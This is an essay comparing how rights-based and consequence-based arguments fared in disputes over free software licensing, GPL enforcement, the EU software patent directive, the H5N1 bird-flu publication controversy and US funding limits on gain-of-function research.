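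The definition changed much less than the argument for it. Nearly all open source licences also meet Stallman's definition of free software, and the GPL meets both definitions.

Stallman objected that the new argument left out the reason the software existed. He argued that a manager who chose Linux because it was reliable would drop it when a proprietary program worked better. He quoted with approval the remark that "Open source is a development methodology; free software is a social movement". His objection implies that people who adopt software for practical reasons will not defend users' freedom when it becomes inconvenient. Companies' later behaviour supports him.

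### Which argument won adoption?

Free software was already spreading before anyone called it "open source". Apache, which had a permissive licence, became the most popular web server in 1996, and Netscape decided to release its browser's source code before the new term was proposed. The name therefore cannot have started the trend, but it probably made it easier for executives to approve what their engineers were already using. IBM adopted Apache in 1998 and announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001.

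Open-source software is now used almost everywhere. Linux has run all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers since 2017. *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award* (Rijo, 2026) reports a claim that Netfilter, the firewall code in Linux, runs in more than 15 billion computers, although the foundation that made the claim did not explain how it got the number. The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. In 2026, an industry letter cited this history to defend open-weight AI models.

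Few of these companies accepted Stallman's claim. In 2001, for example, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux a "cancer" because of the GPL's conditions. Microsoft bought GitHub, the largest host of open source projects, in 2018, but it still sells Windows and Office without source code.

The moral argument mattered more to the people who wrote the code. Karim Lakhani and Robert Wolf surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects in the early 2000s and let them choose up to three reasons for contributing. About a third chose the belief that source code should be open, and 11 per cent chose wanting to defeat proprietary software. More chose needing the program or enjoying the work. Somebody had to write the software before companies could adopt it, so a movement that motivated about a third of its volunteers probably helped adoption a good deal, even though customers ignored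 its reasons.

Companies also moved away from copyleft. WhiteSource, a firm that checks software for licence problems, reported that copyleft licences covered 59 per cent of the open source components it examined in 2012, 33 per cent in 2019 and 22 per cent in 2021. These figures exaggerate the change in some ways, because a ten-line JavaScript package with a permissive licence counts as much as the Linux kernel, and programmers published enormous numbers of such packages in those years. Copyleft also matters less to companies that run software on their own servers, since they do not distribute it. Still, a developer who wants companies to use a new library now usually chooses a permissive licence.

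### Linux and version 3 of the GPL

The two camps disagreed openly over TiVo, a video recorder that ran Linux. Its maker published the source code, as version 2 of the GPL requires, but the recorder checked a digital signature at startup and would not run a kernel the company had not approved. Owners could read and change the code but could not run their changed version on the machine they had bought. Stallman thought this made freedom 1 a sham. Version 3, which the Free Software Foundation published in June 2007, therefore requires makers of consumer devices to supply whatever owners need to install modified software, including keys.

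Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, refused to adopt version 3 of the GNU General Public License. He regarded version 2 as a fair exchange in which he gave people his code and they gave back their improvements, and he thought that what they did with their hardware was their own business. In September 2006 ten leading kernel developers published a statement against the draft of version 3. They objected to its rules on locked devices, its patent clauses and the extra conditions it let programmers attach, and warned that incompatible licences would divide the projects on which Linux depends.

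This was partly a dispute about consequences and partly one about whose rights counted. Torvalds thought a hardware maker was entitled to design its own product, and Stallman thought the product's owner was entitled to control it. The decision not to change the kernel's licence is only partial evidence of conviction, because changing it would have been extremely difficult even if Torvalds had wanted to. Thousands of people own the copyright in parts of Linux, and the project had never asked them to sign it over.

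Some companies avoided version 3 altogether. Apple kept shipping a 2007 version of the command-line program Bash, the last under version 2, and in 2019 made the permissively licensed Zsh the default on new Macs. It also funded Clang, a permissively licensed rival to GNU's compiler. Copyleft thus lost some of its most important users over the stronger moral claim, but without that claim no licence would have clearly protected owners of locked devices.

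### Do courts enforce the terms?

Harald Welte, a Netfilter developer, began taking companies to court in Germany in 2004. That year a Munich court granted an injunction against a wireless router seller that had ignored the GPL. Rijo quotes the Free Software Foundation Europe's view that this work made possible OpenWrt, a free operating system for routers, though the American company Linksys had also released its router code in 2003 after developers complained.

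In the United States the main precedent is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen, a physicist, ran a software project that let hobbyists program the chips in their model locomotives. He released the software under the Artistic License, which was simpler than the GPL and required people who distributed modified copies to credit the authors and describe their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product and did neither. The trial judge thought Jacobsen could at most sue for breach of contract. That would have made it hard to stop the copying, because he had been giving the files away and had lost no sales.

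The Federal Circuit disagreed, ruling that the licence gave permission only to people who met its conditions, so someone who ignored them could be infringing copyright. The judges also said that an author who charges nothing can still have an economic interest to protect, because an open licence can attract contributors, build a reputation and improve the product. They therefore enforced terms like Stallman's, but for economic reasons close to Raymond's. The trial judge still refused an early injunction, but Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

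Authors face practical limits when they try to enforce a licence. Christoph Hellwig, a kernel developer, sued the software company VMware in Hamburg in 2015 and lost because he did not show clearly enough which of the disputed code was his. Larger projects have more authors, which makes it harder for any one of them to sue.

A case in California could remove that obstacle. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 that ran Linux. It was not satisfied with Vizio's responses to requests for the source code, and in 2021 it sued as a customer, not as an author. It argues that the GPL is a contract between Vizio and the developers that also benefits people who buy the televisions. The Conservancy wanted to build a version of the software that does not track what people watch. Vizio has good reason to resist, since most of its gross profit in 2022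 came from advertising and data.

If the customer wins, the law will give customers the claim to the code that Stallman thought they should have. The court has not yet gone that far. FOSS Force (2025) reported that Judge Sandy Leal issued a tentative ruling in December 2025 that Vizio had a duty to provide the code. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) reports that she sent the whole question to trial in February 2026. The parties disagree about whether the GPL's drafters meant buyers to be able to enforce it, and whether Vizio made a separate promise through a menu on the television that offered the source code.

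Vizio won a narrower point on 23 December 2025. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that version 2 of the licence does not oblige Vizio to let users reinstall software "in a manner that preserves all features of the original program". Both law firms take this to mean that manufacturers may lock their devices. In *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), the Conservancy replied that it had never asked for the television's features to keep working, only for the scripts needed to install modified Linux code. The quoted words fit the Conservancy's reading. But the judge also described the duty as providing code for use "in other applications", which suggests she did not expect owners to put it back on the television.

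The trial has slipped repeatedly. Kühn (2026), in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*, reports that the judge took the January date off the calendar about an hour before a hearing. PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial* then gave 10 August as the new date, but in early December the Conservancy's page still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026". Even a win might bring little money, since Baker Botts notes that a non-profit will struggle to prove financial harm, although the court could order Vizio to hand over the code.

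Stallman's side clearly wrote the binding terms. Businesses that never accepted his ethics employ lawyers to comply with his licence, the GPL, and in 2024 a Paris appeals court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay €650,000 for breaking it. His success depended on choosing a method that required only programmers willing to put the GPL on their own work, without the agreement of a legislature or regulator.

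### The European software patent directive

Copyleft does not protect anyone against patents held by outsiders. Copyright covers the text of a program, so a programmer who writes a different program to do the same job does not infringe it. A patent covers the method, and a programmer can infringe it without knowing it exists. A single patent could end a free software project, because the developers earn nothing from each copy and cannot pay royalties on it.

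The European Patent Convention of 1973 excludes computer programs "as such" from patents. The European Patent Office nevertheless granted patents on software that made what it considered a technical contribution, and opponents estimated that it had issued about 30,000. National courts did not always take the same approach. In February 2002 the European Commission proposed a directive on "computer-implemented inventions" to make the law uniform, broadly following the Patent Office's practice.

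| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The Commission, most national governments, the trade group EICTA, Microsoft, Nokia, Siemens and Philips | The Foundation for a Free Information Infrastructure (FFII), free software groups, many small software firms, Red Hat |
| Consequence arguments | Patents reward research; firms need legal certainty and must compete with the US and Japan | Patents slow innovation, favour firms with large portfolios and expose small ones to lawsuits |
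| Rights arguments | Inventors deserve protection for their work | Nobody should own an idea or an algorithm; programmers should control what they write |

In September 2003 the European Parliament passed the directive by 361 votes to 157, but with amendments that would have excluded most software patents and protected programmers who needed to make products work together. The national governments, meeting in the Council, removed most of the amendments in May 2004. Poland then delayed the formal decision, and the Council did not adopt its text until March 2005.

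The directive returned to Parliament for a second reading, where rejecting the Council's text required an absolute majority of members, at least 367 votes. On 6 July 2005 members rejected it by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions.

### Who won the public debate?

Philip Leifeld and Sebastian Haunss tried to explain this result in *Political Discourse Networks and the Conflict over Software Patents in Europe* (2012). The directive's supporters had more money and better access to officials, so a theory based on resources would predict their victory.

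The researchers recorded who made each statement in press coverage of the dispute, which argument it concerned and whether the speaker agreed with it. They then linked any two speakers who took the same position on the same argument. For example, the FFII and a small-business association would be linked if both said that patents hurt small firms, and each further position they shared would strengthen the link. Groups with many strong links count as a *discourse coalition*, whether or not their members ever met.

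Leifeld and Haunss found that opponents of software patents formed the more coherent coalition and came to dominate the public debate despite having fewer resources. For instance, a free software activist who thought nobody should own ideas and a business owner who worried about legal bills could unite around the claim that patents harm small firms.

The method measures what newspapers printed, which may differ from what persuaded members of Parliament. Large companies do much of their lobbying in private meetings, and journalists like stories about volunteers fighting multinationals. The study is good evidence that opponents won the public argument, but weaker evidence that this decided the vote.

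### Did large companies prefer no directive?

The size of the vote against the directive, 648 to 14, is a reason to doubt that moral arguments decided it. Members who had supported the Council's text weeks earlier did not all change their minds about patents. More likely, they feared the amendments. Michel Rocard, the former French prime minister who was guiding the directive through Parliament, had proposed changes that would again have narrowed what companies could patent. Parliament's legal affairs committee rejected most of them in June, but by July they had a real chance of passing in the full chamber. If they became law, Nokia and Siemens could lose patents they already held, whereas without a directive the Patent Office would carry on as before.

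EICTA welcomed the rejection and said it had saved the industry from legislation that might have narrowed patent protection. The FFII celebrated on the same day.

The companies' preference for rejection explains the size of the majority better than it explains the defeat. They gave up a law they had spent three years seeking because the campaign meant their opponents might have the votes to rewrite it. Opponents were also defending existing policy, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that the side doing so in Washington usually wins. Both sides could accept existing policy, which made rejection an easy compromise.

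The directive's opponents won the vote, but they did not establish the principle that ideas in software belong to everyone, or end the practice they opposed. The European Patent Office still grants patents on software that solves a technical problem, and in 2021 its highest board applied the same approach to computer simulations.

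## When scientists claimed freedom to publish dangerous research, what happened?

Scientists who claimed freedom to publish dangerous research usually published it, but mainly because officials and advisers came to think the benefits outweighed the risks. The US government then shifted its focus from publications to funding, where a claim of scientific freedom carries much less weight. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for a broad class of experiments on viruses, bacteria and other pathogens.

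### Three precedents

In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted the government an injunction against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin that wanted to print an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. Warren acknowledged that this was a prior restraint, but reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might contribute to a nuclear war, after which nobody could exercise a right to publish. His reasoning is close to a threshold view of rights. The government abandoned the case in September, after a newspaper in Madison printed a letter with much of the same information. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, and no higher court decided whether Warren had been right.

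Cryptographers avoided a similar fight by agreeing to a voluntary scheme. In 1981, a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers send the National Security Agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes and the authors could refuse. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought the review was unnecessary and would discourage research.

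The third precedent concerned universities generally. In the early 1980s officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American science. President Reagan responded in 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which said that the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Agencies that need secrecy are supposed to decide whether to classify the work before they award the grant.

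Reagan justified the directive by its effects, arguing that American science is strong because scientists exchange ideas freely. University administrators still cite it as a charter of scientific freedom. But it binds only federal agencies and has always allowed restrictions that Congress writes into law.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1, a strain of bird flu, rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed many of the people it has infected. In 2011 two laboratories produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for both studies.

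The findings were a clear case of *dual-use research*, which is done for good ends but has results that could also be used to cause serious harm. Knowing that H5N1 might start a pandemic would help health officials, but it might also help someone who wanted to start one.

Officials sent the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the government. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (December 2011) announced that the board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed this on as a request that the authors and editors could refuse. It also promised to find a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them. The board's later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that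 May Warrant Alternative Communication* called this advice unprecedented.

The journals waited, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment. In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts to Geneva. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), a report from a University of Minnesota research centre, lists Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of their American funder among the experts. The group wanted a longer pause and then full publication. According to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012), its members thought a delay would do more for public health than rushing out partial papers. CIDRAP reported that Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, was disappointed that the group opposed redaction.

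The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers, new data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NIH accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

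### Which arguments did each side use?

Both the majority and the minority on the board argued from consequences. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the majority did not think the revised papers would help anyone misuse the virus in the near term. They thought the findings might help health officials recognize dangerous strains and choose vaccines to stockpile. They also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful information and become less willing to cooperate.

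The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper contained directly usable information. They doubted the benefits would come soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They also thought attention to laboratory mutations might distract officials from the ones that arise in nature.

People outside the board made rights arguments as well.

| | Rights arguments | Consequence arguments |
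|---|---|---|
| For full publication | Requiring permission to publish a paper is censorship; countries that supply virus samples are owed what scientists learn from them | Better surveillance and vaccine planning; continued international cooperation |
| For withholding details | None prominent in the official statements | Someone could misuse the methods; more laboratories might take up the work and have accidents |

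The claim on behalf of countries that supply samples came from an earlier dispute. Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO's laboratories in 2007, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed that countries would share samples and receive part of the benefits. Withholding the findings from countries where the virus was circulating would have been hard to reconcile with that agreement. The fear of accidents appears in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

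The board's members supported unrestricted communication unless the information posed a significant near-term danger, or a danger so great that no benefit could justify it. This presumption gave scientists some of the protection of a right, because anyone who wanted secrecy had to show a serious danger. But the members had adopted it as a policy, and scientists could not have enforced it in court.

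Within four months the board went from favoring withholding the methods to favoring their publication. In its statement after the meeting, NSABB (2012) attributed this to new information that had changed its "risk/benefit calculation". People who argue from consequences ought to change their minds in this way, and the board's explanation probably accounts for much of the change.

Two other things may have affected the vote. The December plan had depended on a secure channel for sharing the details, but by March the government still did not have one, partly for legal reasons. Without it, redaction would have kept the methods from health officials as well as terrorists. Michael Osterholm, a board member who also directs CIDRAP, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the agenda and speakers to produce a vote for publication.

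The First Amendment may have mattered most by influencing what officials tried to do. A court order against *Science* or *Nature* would have been a prior restraint, and the government would have had to prove direct and immediate harm. Asking the editors to cooperate was much easier. There is no evidence that anyone in government considered going to court.

The blog emptywheel (2012) called the board's fears "entirely unfounded" on the day *Science* published Fouchier's paper, when nobody could have known that. More than fourteen years later, there is no known case of anyone misusing the papers. That is better evidence, but it does not rule out a small risk of a very large disaster.

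### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had more legal power than the American board. European Union rules require a licence to export certain goods and technology with military uses, and officials decided that sending Fouchier's methods to an American journal would be an export. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, the trade minister, Henk Bleker, thought he could prevent publication by refusing the licence.

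Fouchier at first said he would never apply for an export licence. In CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, he said he did not want to set a precedent and called the government's demand censorship. This was a rights argument, because it did not depend on how dangerous the paper was. Dutch officials had concluded that the rules' exemption for basic scientific research did not cover his work.

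Fouchier gave way and applied for an export licence before the government had to enforce the requirement. The possible penalty was six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Officials granted the licence, and the paper appeared in June. DutchNews' *‘Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit’* (2013) reported that Erasmus then sued the government, calling the case a point of principle for scientific research.

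In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, and most of its reasoning concerned the exemptions. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the judges read the exemptions strictly to keep the rules effective, and held that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their work counts as basic research. Health Meaning's *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017), a repost of a *Science* news story, reports that the judges also thought the research had a practical aim, and that Fouchier's choices had produced something new even though his methods were already known. They accepted that licensing could delay scientific information but considered preventing the spread of weapons more important.

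Erasmus appealed, and in mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled the ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The court did not endorse either side. According to slides held by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the lower court should not have given a judgment at all.

When the Dutch government granted the licence, it ended Fouchier's chance of a ruling on whether it could require one. He could have obtained a ruling only by being refused, or by publishing without permission and risking prison. The US government avoided a final ruling in the Bernstein case in a similar way, by exempting the source code Bernstein wanted to post. A researcher who objects on principle to needing permission, but whose paper is harmless, is likely to get permission and so lose the chance to test the rule in court.

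Neither side established its principle, but the practical result favoured the government because the requirement stayed in force. Dutch officials believed the litigation had vindicated their approach. The government also asked the Royal Academy of Arts and Sciences who should assess dual-use research and how. The academy's advisers wanted clear rules and no extra bureaucracy.

### From papers to grants

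By March 2012 the American board had concluded that officials should identify dual-use problems early in a project, before anyone had results to publish, rather than intervene once a manuscript was finished. The government had adopted the same idea the day before the board's vote, when it began requiring agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

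The researchers ended their voluntary pause in January 2013. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That July, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and other scientists called for a halt to experiments that might create a pandemic virus until someone had assessed the risks. Another group of scientists replied that the work was safe and necessary. In October the White House imposed a second pause by stopping new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more deadly. People call such experiments *gain-of-function* research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

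The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing proposals to enhance pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A group of officials would weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal before NIH could fund it.

Only four proposals had been referred to this group by July 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. NIH funded three after changes or deletions and did not fund the fourth. NIH told the auditors that it supported about 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving pathogens and toxins on the dual-use list.

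Biosecurity scholars had complained about the review for years. In CISAC's *Stanford Researchers Recommend Stronger Oversight of Risky Research on Pathogens*, David Relman, Lipsitch, Tom Inglesby and their co-authors objected that only government experts took part and that the public could not find out who they were. They also wanted the framework to cover every agency and institution that funded such work. Inglesby, Lipsitch, Relman and two dozen others sent the White House detailed comments in 2023. The GAO found that the health department had still not acted on earlier advice to standardize its terms and explain its reviews to the public.

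Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official testifying to a Senate committee, defended American oversight as imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. The four referrals fit either view, since they could mean that officials missed risky proposals, or that few scientists wanted to do this kind of work and the rest had changed their plans before applying.

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy, due to take effect in a year, that answered some of the complaints. Zimmer and Mueller (2024), in the *New York Times*, reported that it replaced a short list of pathogens with broad categories and also covered threats to crops and livestock. Inglesby called it an important step forward. The final rules were narrower than an earlier proposal that many scientists had opposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*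 (2024). Scientists won this change by telling the government about the proposal's drawbacks.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the 2024 policy and to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. Covid had changed the politics since 2012. Many Republicans believed the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, where the United States had helped pay for research on bat viruses. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from.

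NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told grant holders to review their projects for work that might qualify. In June NIH began ending or suspending awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspensions, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research. An NIH official had identified another 172 awards as candidates. The American Society for Microbiology protested that the suspensions would slow the development of treatments and diagnostic tests.

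The U.S. government issued the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, in July 2026. It bars agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere, or any life sciences research in countries of concern. The first ban covers experiments that could cause serious harm to society and that seek or risk one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, resist a treatment or infect a new host. A new independent body reviews research that might meet this definition, and can recommend funding only if it concludes that the work falls outside the ban.

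Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended the policy partly on the principle that some research is too risky to pursue. The ban is not absolute, however. A footnote to the definition allows an experiment's medical benefits to be weighed against its possible harms, so the ban rests on a comparison of consequences made in advance.

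Suppose a university laboratory asks NIH to fund a study of how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug. The 2017 framework covered pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably, so the proposal would probably have gone through ordinary review. The 2026 policy covers any microbe that can cause disease, and drug resistance is one of the seven outcomes.

The lead scientist must now state in writing whether the study might meet the definition. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university analyse its risks and benefits. If NIH is interested, they write a fuller analysis and a plan to change the experiment so it stays outside the ban. The review body then has about 90 days to advise NIH.

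If, after funding begins, the bacteria develop an unexpected trait that may meet the definition, the scientist must stop work and notify NIH within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognize and report the trait could lose its grant and its eligibility for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of initial "no" answers each year.

The policy does not restrict all risky work. Someone who designs a new pathogen entirely on a computer can still receive federal money, unless an institution or person of concern is involved. A company that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow the rules, and officials acknowledged that they would need a new law to stop such research everywhere in the United States.

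### Why scientific freedom counts for less against a funder

Scientists who claim scientific freedom usually mean freedom from interference. A funder who rejects a proposal doesn't violate that freedom, because declining to help a scientist is different from censoring one. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), holding that the government may fund one activity without funding an alternative it disfavours. If every refusal violated a right, NIH would violate the rights of most of its grant applicants, since it rejects most proposals.

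An experiment is also harder to defend as speech than a paper. A ban on an experiment would usually face only rational basis review, so a legislature could ban the experiment and still be unable to ban the article describing it.

Funders also have an advantage in timing because they act before there are any results. A censor has to act against a finished paper, which a judge can read and a newspaper can print, as happened with the hydrogen bomb article. Applicants already expect to persuade reviewers that their work is worth the money, so the funder does not have to prove that the work is dangerous. If Fouchier proposed his study to NIH today, the new rules would probably bar it before there was a manuscript to publish.

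Governments can also use funding to influence researchers they cannot censor. American officials had no power to stop a Dutch scientist from publishing in a European journal, but they could have refused to pay for his work. Officials can present such a refusal as a duty to taxpayers. Announcing the new policy, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the government had a duty to protect Americans and "not fund research that could put them at risk", VOA reported. This resembles a rights claim on the public's behalf, although the argument still depends on the research being risky.

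Funders face some limits. In 1991 a federal judge in Washington ruled for Stanford University after NIH tried to control the publication of preliminary results from an artificial heart project it was funding. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require AIDS organizations to adopt its view of prostitution as a condition of funding. Both rulings suggest that the government has more freedom to choose what it funds than to control what its grantees say.

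Parts of the 2026 policy come close to these limits. A scientist's plan for reducing risk may include telling journals about the work before submitting a paper, and other controls on sharing information, which can become conditions of the grant. Universities that receive federal money must also look for and report dangerous research funded by others. ASPR (2026), the health department office that published the policy, denies any intention to impede publication. A scientist whom officials ordered to withhold results would have a much stronger First Amendment claim than one who had never received federal money.

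When one government pays for most of the research in a field, losing its money can end a project as surely as a ban, so scientists might object that this legal distinction ignores what happens in a laboratory. This is a good reason for funders to be careful. But it supports a consequence argument, about what everyone loses when a grant is refused, more than a claim that the scientist was entitled to the grant.

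### Is the lost research worth having?

Virologists and microbiologists have opposed the funding rules mainly because of their effects. ASM (2026) objected that the definitions were broad, that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was unclear, and that bans on large areas of research would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should instead invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research. Free-speech lawyers also talk about a chill, but she was referring to research that would not be done.

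Even Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, was uneasy about the policy. He said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that officials could apply it too permissively or too restrictively. Biosecurity scholars have reason to worry about both, because under a vague rule a cautious university may give up useful tuberculosis research while a confident scientist certifies a risky experiment as harmless.

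The evidence on benefits is mixed. Seven of the eight experts the GAO interviewed agreed that gain-of-function research on dangerous pathogens had advanced scientific knowledge, though one thought the advances were incremental. The experts split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. One said researchers had used it to test a Covid vaccine quickly. Another said companies develop vaccines against threats that appear in nature, not ones made in a laboratory.

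The evidence on harm also has gaps. Seven of the eight experts agreed that the research carried risks of accident or misuse, but the auditors found no outbreak definitely traced to it in the articles and reports they reviewed. One expert was convinced that Covid had come from such research, and another thought it possible. Eight experts and a handful of articles are too few to settle the question, but the disagreement makes the definition of dangerous research especially important, because reviewers will have to estimate benefits that experts disagree about.

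Disease surveillance has suffered as well as laboratory work. In October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but forbade it to look for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The tuberculosis and other projects suspended in 2025 must wait until agencies issue their instructions, which were due in mid-November, and the new review system is in place.

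## Under what conditions did rights arguments win?

Rights arguments did best when a whole industry wanted the same outcome and when the people deciding did not expect the technology to cause mass deaths. They also did better when people made them before a binding rule existed. None of these conditions separates every win from every loss in the nine disputes in the table, and nine disputes are too few to prove that any of them mattered.

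A commercial ally, in the table, is a company or industry that stood to gain if the rights side won.

| Dispute | Rights side v. other side | Venue; control point | Commercial ally | Foreign availability | Harm feared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Code is speech and messages are private v. encryption hides enemies | Commerce Department, courts, Congress; export licence | Software companies, banks | High | Lost intelligence, hidden terrorists | Rule: most controls ended. Principle: one appeals court calls source code speech. Practice: strong encryption ships freely |
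| Clipper chip | Government should not hold citizens' keys v. police need access | White House, phone buyers; government purchasing | Computer makers | High | Unreadable criminal calls | Rule: voluntary standard failed. Principle: none. Practice: few people bought the phones |
| Open-source adoption | Users may study, change and share programs v. owners may keep code secret | Company buyers, courts; copyright licence | IBM, Red Hat | Not relevant | Lost software sales | Rule: no new law. Principle: courts enforce the licences. Practice: almost universal use |
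| Software patents | Nobody should own ideas v. inventors deserve protection | European Parliament; patent grants | Small software firms | Not relevant | Less innovation | Rule: directive rejected. Principle: none. Practice: patent office carried on |
| Bird flu papers | Scientists may publish v. someone could copy the virus | Advisory board, journals, Dutch officials; publication | None prominent | One team was Dutch | Pandemic | Rule: US advice reversed, Dutch licence stayed. Principle: none. Practice: both papers appeared |
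| Pathogen research funding | Scientific freedom v. some experiments are too risky | White House, NIH; grants | None prominent | Others can pay for the work | Pandemic | Rule: funding ban. Principle: none. Practice: projects stopped |
| DVD code | Posting code is speech v. the program enables piracy | Federal courts; distribution | None; film studios opposed | High | Copied films | Rule: ban stood. Principle: code between programmers is speech. Practice: others kept posting it |
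| Gun files | Sharing files is speech v. the guns are untraceable | State legislature, federal courts; distribution | Only the publisher | High outside New Jersey | Armed criminals | Rule: law stands. Principle: plaintiffs must show expressive use. Practice: publisher blocks unlicensed residents |
| TikTok | Users may speak and listen v. China can collect their data | Congress, Supreme Court; ownership | Only TikTok | Not relevant | Foreign spying | Rule: law upheld. Principle: none new. Practice: app continues under new owners |

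The rights side got all or most of the rule it wanted on encryption exports, Clipper, software patents and the bird flu papers. Open-source software spread without any new law. The rights side lost the other four disputes.

### A venue that can enforce the right

Encryption exports fit this condition best. Exporters could almost never ask a judge to review a licensing decision, and FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy But Not Gone* (1999) explained that a constitutional claim was almost the only way to get into court. Bernstein could therefore sue over the loss of his right to publish, whereas lost sales gave a software company no grounds to sue.

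Access to a court that could strike down a law was neither sufficient nor necessary for winning. TikTok lost nine to none at the Supreme Court, which can strike down any federal law, and opponents of the Clipper chip won without a court ruling.

TikTok had done better in 2020, when it argued that President Trump had exceeded his emergency economic powers by prohibiting transactions with its owner. Federal courts blocked the prohibitions on that ground, as the Supreme Court recounted in its 2025 opinion. Congress then passed a law naming TikTok, which removed that objection. Judges may find it easier to rule that an official lacks authority than that Congress has violated a right.

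Courts also require a plaintiff who has been harmed. In the gun-file case, the plaintiffs relied on the right to bear arms as well as on free speech. The trial judge dismissed the right-to-bear-arms claim because, as the Third Circuit explained, the plaintiffs had not alleged that the law had stopped anyone from printing a gun.

None of the rights side's four wins over a rule came from a final court judgment, while three of its four defeats were court judgments. This makes courts look less useful to the rights side than they are, because governments are more likely to fight a case to the end when they expect to win. A government that fears losing can change the rule and ask the judges to drop the case. Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the US government did this with Bernstein's lawsuit. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, which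 had opposed Clipper, but the sequence they describe is not in dispute.

### A commercial interest on the same side

The dispute over encryption exports also fits this condition best, because officials lifted controls in roughly the order of the exports' commercial value. The Clipper chip dispute fits too. Kehl and colleagues report that 26 of the largest American computer companies criticized the plan through their trade association in 1993, including AT&T, which had agreed to put the chip in a phone.

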